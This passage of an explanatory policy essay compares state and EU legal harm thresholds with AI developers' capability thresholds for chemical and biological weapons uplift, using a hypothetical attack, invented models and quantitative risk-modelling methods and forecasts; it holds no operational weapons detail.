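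The EU sets a much lower harm threshold. Under the AI Act, an incident that directly or indirectly leads to one person's death is a "serious incident", and the provider of a model with systemic risk must report it without undue delay.

### A chemical attack with 60 deaths

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a man releases a toxic chemical in a crowded building. Sixty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and property damage is minor. He had used an AI model available in all three states and in Europe. Its developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has signed the EU code.

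Before the attack, the developer's duties depended on what it could foresee. If there was a foreseeable and material risk that the model would give expert-level help with an attack of this size, the model already posed a catastrophic risk under the state laws. The developer's framework should have included a capability threshold to detect that risk. Under the EU code, the developer should have placed the model in a tier based on its capabilities and decided whether the risk was acceptable.

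The table shows what happens after the attack if the model gave expert-level help that contributed materially to it. The two older American texts are included for comparison.

| Regime | Harm figure for people | Do 60 deaths reach it? | Deadline for reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Yes | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Yes | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief |
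| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Yes | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| EU, AI Act and code | None | One death is enough for a report | Without undue delay |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | No | Replaced in 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | Mass casualties, with no number | Unclear | Vetoed in 2024 |

Small changes to the facts would alter these answers. If the attack had killed 40 people and seriously injured 10, the total would be exactly 50, just short of the threshold in all three states. Another 40 serious injuries on top of the 60 deaths would have brought the total up to even the old New York figure. If the model had only repeated instructions from a public source, the exclusion for public information would probably apply, and the 60 deaths would not legally count as the result of a catastrophic risk. In Europe,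 the developer would still have to consider whether its model had indirectly led to the deaths.

The deadlines also depend on when the company learns of its model's role. Suppose the police recover the attacker's conversations and show them to the company on 20 March, and its specialists confirm on 27 March that the help was expert-level. If the conversations alone justify a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the reports to New York and Illinois are due by 23 March. The report to California is due on 4 April if the company "discovered" the incident when it saw the conversations, or on 11 April if it did so only when the specialists confirmed the level of help. If the conversations also mention an accomplice with a second device, the company has 24 hours to tell the police.

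Sixty deaths do not automatically move the model into a higher tier under any of these regimes. The attack is strong evidence that the model has a capability the company's tests may have missed, and the company should retest the model for it. The state laws require a large developer to describe what would make it update its framework, so it could list such an attack in advance.

New York and Illinois penalize companies for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making misleading statements, or breaking their own frameworks. Illinois also penalizes failing to have an audit. The deaths themselves don't violate either law. Neither law gives victims' families a new right to sue, so they would have to rely on other laws.

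### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

AI companies often have much larger disasters in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its upper tier for chemical and biological weapons in terms of events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which caused 7 million confirmed deaths, 140,000 times the state figure. The casualty figure in OpenAI's description of severe harm is between these two, but its financial figure is at least 100 times the states' $1 billion.

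Anthropic addresses the difference in a footnote to its policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It doesn't adopt any legal definition and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The 60 deaths in the example would therefore be catastrophic under California law but not in the policy's sense.

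There is a reasonable case for two figures. A low figure suits duties that take little effort, such as writing a report, because they are worth imposing even when the expected harm is small. The state figure is close to the one in HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents. A company tier can require strict security and identity checks for many legitimate users, which is easier to justify when millions of lives are at risk.

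The meaning of "catastrophic" is unclear even within Anthropic's own policy. Its lower tier covers chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for "catastrophic" damage. If such damage had to destabilise global systems, hardly any chemical weapon would qualify, since even the attack on Halabja didn't come close to doing so. The tier explicitly includes chemical weapons, so Anthropic presumably means something less extreme there, but a reader can't tell whether 60 deaths would be enough.

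There could also be legal consequences, because SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. A company might announce that its new model poses "negligible catastrophic risk", meaning that the model couldn't help anyone start a pandemic. If the same model could give expert-level help with a chemical attack on a crowded building, California's authorities might consider the announcement misleading. The law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A published explanation like Anthropic's would support that defence, while a company that switched between the two meanings without warning would find it harder to defend itself.

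## Writing the capability definition

State laws let developers choose their own capability thresholds, so companies write most of the wording that determines when they must strengthen safeguards. A definition is usually a sentence or two, and changing one phrase can put a model in a different tier.

A full definition has five parts: who gets help, what the help is for, how much the help must add, which baseline the comparison uses, and how severe the result could be. Anthropic's lower tier, CB-1, has all of them except the baseline. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, applies the tier to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

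### What each part does

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) gave more detail for a similar tier called CBRN-3, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. An appendix explained that Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start. These assumptions matter a great deal, because almost any model would look harmless if the attackers were assumed to have only a week and no money.

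Anthropic chose 2023 because it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating, which a comparison with last year's model would hide. It acknowledged in the same footnote that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice, and explained that the note was meant to clarify the threshold.

The choice between "and" and "or" in a definition can change which models meet it. The main text of version 2.1 covered help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix said "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that gives excellent advice on production but none on deployment meets the appendix's definition but arguably does not meet the main text's. The same is true of a model that helps only with deployment, which may have been where Aum Shinrikyo most needed help in Tokyo. The current policy still uses "and" but no longer has the appendix.

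"Significantly" is harder to define. One evaluator may call the invented assistant's help significant because it triples a beginner's chance of success, while another may disagree because 97 out of 100 attempts still fail, and both readings fit the definition. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Keeping the list secret makes sense because a detailed list of dangerous capabilities could help an attacker decide what to ask for, but it also meant that the public couldn't read the most precise part of the definition.

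The severity condition about catastrophic damages first appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the tier. Under version 2.1, any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted, however few people it could kill. CB-1 is therefore narrower than CBRN-3, but its description of the attacker has hardly changed.

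### How five companies fill in the parts

Four other developers have published definitions useful for comparison: OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta in its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so anyone who needs the exact wording should check for a newer edition.

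| Company and date of text | Lower tier | Upper tier | Baseline | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | CB-2: replaces scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team can develop and deploy a novel weapon | None stated for CB-1; a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for CB-2 | "Catastrophic damages" for CB-1; comparable to or worse than COVID-19 for CB-2 |
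| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Tools available in 2021, for High | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, in reference scenarios | No separate upper tier | None in the wording of the threshold | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
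| Meta, February 2025 | High: significant uplift towards a threat scenario, without enabling it | Critical: would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Implied by "uniquely" | Catastrophic outcomes that Meta lists first |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | None | None | None in the figure itself |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm applies to its whole framework, so High and Critical have the same minimum severity. A model is High if it makes existing routes to that harm easier, and Critical if it opens new ones. Anthropic's upper tier, by contrast, requires much greater harm than its lower one.

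Google DeepMind's wording combines "expected harm" with "severe scale", so it is unclear which of the invented assistant's harm figures would count. Its 4 expected deaths per year don't look severe, but its 2,000 deaths per attack do. The wording also includes no number to compare either figure with, so the threshold depends heavily on the reference scenarios and how Google DeepMind's analysts use them.

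Meta works in the opposite direction from the others, starting with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as known weapons of medium impact spreading to people with low or moderate skill. It then works out scenarios that could lead to each outcome and tests whether a model supplies what a scenario needs. Because Meta derives the capability from the harm, the two are less likely to be mismatched. The weak point is the word "uniquely" in Meta's definition, which creates the same loophole as in the Frontier Model Forum's narrower outcome-based threshold.

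xAI's figure is the easiest to check, and it measures something different. It is a condition for releasing a model and concerns how often the model, with its safeguards on, answers questions that it should refuse. A model with an expert's knowledge of weapons passes if it refuses reliably, and a model that knows nothing fails if it tries to answer. The figure also looks stricter than it may be. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. In reality a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but attackers can also learn which phrasings work.

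### Agreement about beginners

The lower tiers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover help to people without much expertise or money, and the first outcome on Meta's list concerns similar people. This is a lot of agreement among competitors that write their policies separately. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds also describes a threshold for help to non-experts.

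Anthropic's reason, given in 2025, was that helping people with basic training could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and that it saw no clear grounds to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. So many people have science degrees that a small rise in each one's chance of success can raise the total expected harm a lot. The lower tier is also easier to study, because researchers can recruit beginners and, for known weapons, can judge answers against established science.

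The definitions agree less closely than they seem to, because they differ on both the attacker and the baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker by education, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. One description would cover a wealthy person with no scientific training, and the other a poor person with a doctorate. Public chatbots also improved greatly between 2021 and 2023, so a new model that is only as helpful as the best model of 2023 would add nothing over a 2023 baseline but might add a good deal over OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

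The companies' definitions differ above the lower tier because the companies disagree about what currently prevents someone from developing a new weapon. Anthropic's definition is based on the shortage of top specialists. OpenAI's covers a system that helps an expert develop a threat the expert couldn't have invented alone, and also a system that needs no people in the laboratory. For example, an AI system connected to automated equipment that could produce a known, regulated biological agent from start to finish would be Critical under OpenAI's definition. It wouldn't reach Anthropic's upper tier, because the agent isn't novel. Under Google DeepMind's definition, it would be in the same tier as a model that gives useful advice to amateurs.

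This is probably due in part to a lack of evidence. Nobody has watched a team develop a novel pandemic weapon with an AI system's help. Few people are well qualified to say what such a team would lack, and most of them can't discuss it in public. Each company has therefore had to guess what the bottleneck is and write that guess into its definition.

### How Anthropic rewrote its upper tier

Anthropic has defined its upper tier in three ways since March 2025, and the latest change shows how hard it can be to tell whether a revision makes a policy stricter.

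Version 2.1 introduced the tier as CBRN-4, which applied to models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Under the more concrete criterion in Anthropic's appendix, a model would qualify if it enabled a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

Version 3.0 replaced this definition on 24 February 2026. The new tier covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors (for example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts) make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The potential damages had to be "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The definition no longer mentioned states. The word "novel" was in the tier's heading but not in the sentence defining it. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 kept this wording.

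The phrase "significantly help" soon caused trouble because it covers so much. A model that reads the scientific literature quickly saves time for any team of biologists, including one that intends harm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports the model's safety tests, acknowledged that many models already met the literal wording. Anthropic still held that its models had not crossed the threshold, so it was applying the meaning it had intended.

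Version 3.3 changed the definition's wording on 26 May, 91 days after version 3.0 took effect, and Anthropic (2026) published it with a redline of the edits. Version 3.4 keeps the new definition. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to carry out the whole process, from designing the agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

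Most of the detail is in the footnotes. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. The small number of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means, for instance, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The harm is, in particular, an event "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19.

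| Part of the definition | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 | Effect on how easily a model reaches the tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
| What the help is for | Making or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | The whole process of designing and deploying a novel agent | Harder |
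| How much help | Significant | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist | Much harder |
| Baseline | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer, and easier than with a baseline that moves |
| Severity | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 | Easier |

The effect of the first row is unclear. A team with more money can do more with the same advice, so a weaker model may be enough for it to finish. But the team can also do more without the model, and what it could have done anyway doesn't count as the model's contribution.

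The severity condition clearly became stricter for Anthropic, since weapons no worse than COVID-19 now count. How much stricter depends on how many possible weapons fall between "comparable to" and "far beyond" COVID-19. If "far beyond" means ten times as deadly, and death tolls from attacks had the same heavy tail that Corral found for epidemics, about twice as many possible events would now qualify, though nobody knows whether attacks have that tail.

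### Why scarcity matters

The amount of help needed changed the most, and the reasoning behind the new wording is sensible. Suppose only 300 people in the world could lead a certain kind of weapons project, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing if asked. If a team approaches all of them, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. A model that can do the specialist's job raises the team's chance of getting that expertise to 100%, because nobody has to agree. If 10,000 people had the expertise, at least one would almost certainly agree, and the model would add very little. On this reasoning, a model is most dangerous when it replaces expertise that attackers would struggle to recruit.

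The wording also includes the empirical claim that scarce expertise is currently the primary barrier. If that is wrong, a dangerous model could fall below the tier. Panjabi sees physical work as the main barrier, but he was writing mostly about people without advanced training, so he and Anthropic may both be right about different attackers. Still, a model that solved a well-funded team's practical problems but couldn't replace a great scientist might make an attack much more likely without reaching CB-2.

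### Clarification or weakening

In its list of policy updates, Anthropic wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to better track the threat model of concern. But in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated two days later, it printed the old and new texts side by side and called the change a clarification of what it had meant. It added that its earlier arguments that a model hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

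The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this description in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and counts it as another weakening of the policy. He also doubts the reasoning behind it, arguing that the many obstacles facing an attacker form a kind of defence in depth, so help with any of them matters. He presumes that a well-funded state would have some chance of success with only second-tier virologists, and he doesn't think a model has to cover the whole process to be dangerous. Still, he believes Anthropic knows what it is doing, and he can see why someone would take its position. His main complaint is about the framing, and he wishes Anthropic had announced the change more prominently.

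Some invented models help to test the claim that the new threshold is strictly harder.

| What the model can do | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the time an expert team needs to develop a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, which the team could have developed anyway | Reached | Not reached |
| Gives useful advice at every stage of developing such a weapon, but the team still has to recruit a specialist | Reached | Not reached |
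| Helps a team to obtain and deploy an existing agent far deadlier than COVID-19 | Reached, unless the heading's "novel" counts | Not reached |
| Replaces the specialist for a novel weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, but is no help with anything worse | Not reached | Reached |

The last row shows that the new threshold isn't strictly harder to reach, because a model could reach it without having reached the old one. Mowshowitz doesn't discuss the severity footnote in that passage, but he is probably right that the new threshold is harder in practice. It is hard to imagine a model that can replace a world-leading specialist for one novel weapon but gives no significant help with a deadlier one. Models like those in the first two rows are much easier to imagine, and Anthropic says many models had already met the old wording.

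Anthropic claims that its earlier arguments that a model was below the old threshold also show that it is below the new one. This would be true if the threshold had moved up, so it doesn't establish that the change was only a clarification. For that, any model below the new threshold would also have to be below the old one. The concession in the Opus 4.7 card suggests that this doesn't hold, at least for the thresholds as written.

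Anthropic considers that Opus 4.8 gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but says there is uncertainty about how much it may speed up people who already have expertise. That uncertainty would have been central under the February wording, because speeding up a team backed by experts is a natural reading of "significantly help". The May revision left out this kind of help, so the uncertainty now hardly affects whether the model has reached the tier.

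Anthropic had a case for changing the text. A threshold that many models already meet can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and a company that keeps applying an unwritten intention is asking outsiders to trust it. But advance commitments are supposed to prevent a company from rewriting a threshold once its models have met the wording. Anthropic could have dealt with both problems by stating which of its models met the old wording and why its existing safeguards were enough for them, and then changing the definition. Mowshowitz asks for something similar: if Opus 4.8 had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, he would want Anthropic to say so explicitly. He believes it hadn't.

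The safeguards attached to the tier stayed the same. For a model that reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. They call for a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get dangerous help from the model or steal its weights, which would probably require security around level 4 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations alone, because it thinks that a careful company that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe. Admitting that a model had reached CB-2 would therefore immediately require less of Anthropic than the tier's description suggests, which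 weakens the incentive to avoid admitting it but doesn't remove that incentive.

### Why Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance

A definition can be vague if it is paired with a precise test. A company could leave "significantly help" undefined and promise that any model scoring above 80% on a named test will count as having reached the tier. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy instead required a positive case that a model is far enough below each threshold.

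Anthropic lists two reasons in its changelog. Tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be too cautious relative to the threshold that matters. The best tests also changed too often for the board of directors to practically approve them beforehand. The same update removed a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. In a review of its first year, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques.

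In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. It explained that capability thresholds don't naturally come in matching groups. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

These reasons are good but limited. Anthropic recalls that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces. A company that had finalized its tests then would have designed them for a chatbot that answers questions. Models can now browse the web, run code and take many steps without supervision, and a test of single answers would miss most of these abilities.

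The drawback is that more depends on judgement. Anthropic acknowledges this, warning that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation harmonised across countries. Until then, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies review the arguments.

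Anthropic's policy doesn't yet guarantee a full external review of the risk report for a model that reaches CB-2. The policy requires one only if the report has significant redactions and covers models that have reached a separate threshold, for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees parts of Anthropic's governance, can also request one.

The default has also changed. Under version 2.1, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. Version 3.4 instead commits the company to discussing in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. An honest company might reach the same decision under both rules. But a vague definition, which made it harder to show that a model was below a threshold under the old rule, gives the company more room to reach that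 conclusion under the new one.

### What assessors find missing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment that gave OpenAI 0% for its numerical risk tolerance, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

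The assessors criticise companies for describing severity vaguely and leaving out probabilities. In the table of company definitions, for example, neither "severe scale" nor "catastrophic damages" has a number, and none of the tiers has a probability. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm but doesn't say how likely that harm must be before a model counts as High.

Companies have a reasonable excuse for omitting probabilities, because nobody can yet estimate them well for biological attacks. They have less excuse for leaving severity vague, since OpenAI has published a figure. Anthropic partly specifies severity by comparing it with COVID-19, but doesn't state which death count it means.

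A definition with all five parts is not difficult to write. For the invented assistant, the upper tier might apply to any model that at least doubles a person's chance of being able to carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people, compared with the same person using the internet and the best AI models of 2023. The definition would specify that this person has an undergraduate science degree, adequate funding and a year to spend. It is longer than most of the published definitions, but it would leave two evaluators much less room to disagree about its meaning.

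People could still disagree about whether a model meets a precise definition. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to attempt an attack, so they would have to choose harmless tasks and argue that doing better on them means doing better at a real attack. A precise definition also makes its arbitrary choices easier to see. Someone will ask why the tier requires a doubling, or a year, or 1,000 deaths, and the company will need an answer that connects the capability to the harm.

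## Translating between harm and capability

A capability threshold and a harm figure describe the same danger only if someone can calculate one from the other. The formula for expected annual harm, N × P × H, connects them, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. Capability tests mostly provide evidence about P, while a severity tier specifies H, so connecting the two requires an estimate of all three terms.

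P is hard to estimate in one go. Analysts therefore divide an attack into stages, estimate the chance of getting through each, and multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is conditional on the attacker having passed all the earlier stages. Anterola and colleagues point out that this makes the product exact. Multiplying overall success rates instead can give a badly wrong answer, because attackers who pass one difficult stage tend to be good at the others. Suppose one group in five is skilled enough to pass two particular stages every time, and every other group fails both. Each stage has an overall success rate of 0.2, so multiplying gives 0.04. But the true chance of passing both is 0.2, because any group that passes the first stage will also pass the second.

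### One capability gain, two harm tiers

A hypothetical attack has five stages with conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Their product is 0.0018, or about 1 in 556. With two attempts a year, an attack would succeed about once every 278 years. An AI system then doubles the chance of passing the first stage, from 0.5 to 1.

| | Expected deaths per year if a success kills 1,000 | Expected deaths per year if a success kills 1 million |
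| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the AI system | 3.6 | 3,600 |
| With the AI system | 7.2 | 7,200 |
| Added by the AI system | 3.6 | 3,600 |

The system has the same capability in both columns, but the attacks are two levels apart on the severity ladder. A limit of 100 added deaths per year would allow the system in one case and forbid it in the other. The capability "doubles a beginner's chance of passing the first stage" therefore doesn't belong to any harm tier until somebody specifies the attack.

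Going from harm to capability is just as hard. A system could add 3,600 expected deaths per year by doubling either P for the deadlier attack or the number of people who attempt it. No increase in P for the less deadly attack could add that many, because its two attempts per year would kill only 2,000 people even if both succeeded. This is another reason to give chemical attacks and contagious agents separate harm figures.

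### Easy stages and bottlenecks

Doubling the probability of success at any stage doubles P, so the same proportional improvement has the same effect at every stage. But stages differ in how much they can improve. In the example, the first stage's probability can at most double, while the second's can increase fivefold. If attackers already pass a stage 95% of the time, perfect help with it raises P by about 5%.

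If one stage is close to impossible, help with the other stages adds much less risk. If the fourth stage has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, P falls to 0.000009 and the deadlier attack causes 18 expected deaths per year. Doubling the probability of the first stage then adds only 18 deaths, compared with 3,600 before. A system that made the other four stages certain would raise P to just 0.001, below the 0.0018 in the original example. A system that only restored the fourth stage to 0.2 would add 3,582 deaths.

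This is a good reason not to panic when an AI system answers biology questions well. Anterola and colleagues find that AI helps most at stages where attackers lack information, and that the main barriers are now at stages that require materials or hands-on skill. They don't expect this to last, because biological design tools and automated laboratories may turn physical problems into ones AI can help solve. Gains at several stages multiply, so if a system doubled all five probabilities in the original example, P would rise 32-fold, to 0.0576.

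### More than one route through a stage

Multiplying stages can understate the risk if attackers have alternatives. When any of several independent routes will get an attacker through a stage, the chance of passing is

p = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

where each r is the chance that one route works. Three routes with a 0.2 chance each give the stage a probability of 0.488. An analyst who considered only one of them would have written 0.2. If both the second and fourth stages of the invented attack have three such routes, P is about 0.0107, six times the original figure.

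Anterola and colleagues think that two stages in their biological model have substitutable routes, so they treat a simple product as a lower bound on the risk to the extent that attackers can switch between routes. They leave open how far attackers can switch, and expect this to depend on the attacker. A well-funded team may be able to try all three routes, while an individual may have the time and money for only one. The routes may also fail together, for instance if each requires a skill the attacker lacks.

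An analyst who leaves out alternative routes will understate the danger and overstate the effect of a safeguard. In a model with a single route, closing that route stops the attack, but in a model with three, closing one reduces the chance of passing the stage from 0.488 to 0.36, a fall of about a quarter.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Somebody still has to supply the probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a procedure with six steps:

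1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method, then keep a representative set. Their categories for cyberattacks gave 560 combinations, far too many to model.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario. It includes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of passing each step, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.
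4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that provide evidence of how much an AI system could help with each part of the model.
5. Ask experts how each part would change at several levels of AI capability.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total risk.

The fifth step links capability to harm. Experts look at a test task and imagine an AI system that can reliably solve it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using this system would complete a given step. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a rough curve relating test performance to probability.

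Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. Finally, a computer draws a value for each part of the risk model from these ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of totals can support a statement such as "a model with this score has a 90% chance of causing more than $1 billion in expected annual damage".

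Researchers have so far tested the method thoroughly only on cyberattacks. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one scenario. In another check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of data, and a biosecurity expert would have much less data to check a false number against.

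The procedure is also slow. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant danger, and Murray and colleagues expect such people to be rarer in biology than in cybersecurity. They therefore experiment with language models that simulate experts. When these simulated experts worked from two tests of similar abilities, their uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which shows that the estimates are consistent, though they could still be wrong.

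For contagious agents, the most serious limitation concerns H. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, so Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Past epidemics followed this pattern. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### A common floor for cyberattacks but not for biology

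Anterola and colleagues applied this approach in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026). They wanted every company to share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it, so that outsiders could compare and audit the companies. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausibly $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to that cost. They present this as a first attempt because many of the inputs are their own judgements and the calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders.

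The floor Anterola and colleagues propose requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish, within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The floor doesn't use the $68 billion, and the researchers write that it would stand even if their harm figures changed, because going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is a real change in capability.

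They also want to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, so the rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This condition has no effect with the type of interval they specify, because one success in ten attempts already gives a lower end of about 0.3%. Requiring the lower end to be above 2%, for example, would solve the problem, since two successes in ten would pass and one would not.

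Even with decades of cybercrime data, the harm calculation served mainly as background, and a visible jump in capability determined the threshold. This makes the threshold easy to check, but nobody can say how much harm it corresponds to.

Biology had no equivalent jump to use. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers the whole chain of stages, is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and has support from more than one company, but found none. They also found no published expert estimates that cover AI's help at every stage, relative to a stated baseline, in a form that several companies accept. They couldn't rely on history either, because of the same absence of past attacks that made their numbers impossible to check. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is now working on such expert estimates in connection with the EU's AI Act.

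In the meantime, Anterola and colleagues describe what a biological floor might look like. Analysts would run many simulations of the chance of success with and without AI. The floor would apply if the ratio between the two exceeded a preset figure at the 90th percentile of the simulations. If that figure were 2, AI would have to at least double the chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations. The improvement would also have to come mainly from the bottleneck stages. They add this condition because they think gains at the early, informational stages could otherwise trigger the floor while leaving P unchanged.

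That reasoning holds for a stage that attackers already pass almost every time. For other stages, it conflicts with their own formula, in which doubling the chance of passing an early stage doubles P, however difficult the later ones are. The main problem is that a ratio doesn't reflect how large P was to begin with. In the invented attack, the same doubling at the first stage added 18 expected deaths per year when the fourth stage was nearly impossible and 3,600 when it wasn't. A limit on added successful attacks per year would distinguish these cases, but it requires an estimate of N, which Anterola and colleagues don't give for biology.

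### Forecasting the whole risk

Researchers can also skip the stages and ask people for the probability of a disaster. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then said how their estimate would change if large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, reached various capabilities.

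A summary by the institute that ran the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts:

| Scenario | Yearly probability |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce influenza virus | 1.25% |
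| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

Most participants thought that AI wouldn't reach the capability in the second row, matching the virologists, until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

This error also affects the baseline. A forecaster who gives a 0.3% probability overall and 1.5% if the capability arrives can't consistently put the chance of its arrival above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't have to fit together this way, but the experts clearly assumed in their baseline that the capability would probably not arrive in time. Once it had arrived, the 0.3% estimate was out of date by their own reasoning.

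The 1.5% forecast may include the expected effect of later models as well as the one that passed the test. The question was about a test in early 2026 and an epidemic in 2028. A participant might reasonably have raised the forecast because they expected AI that reached this level so early to be far more capable two years later. The increase therefore doesn't imply that the virology result itself made an epidemic five times as likely.

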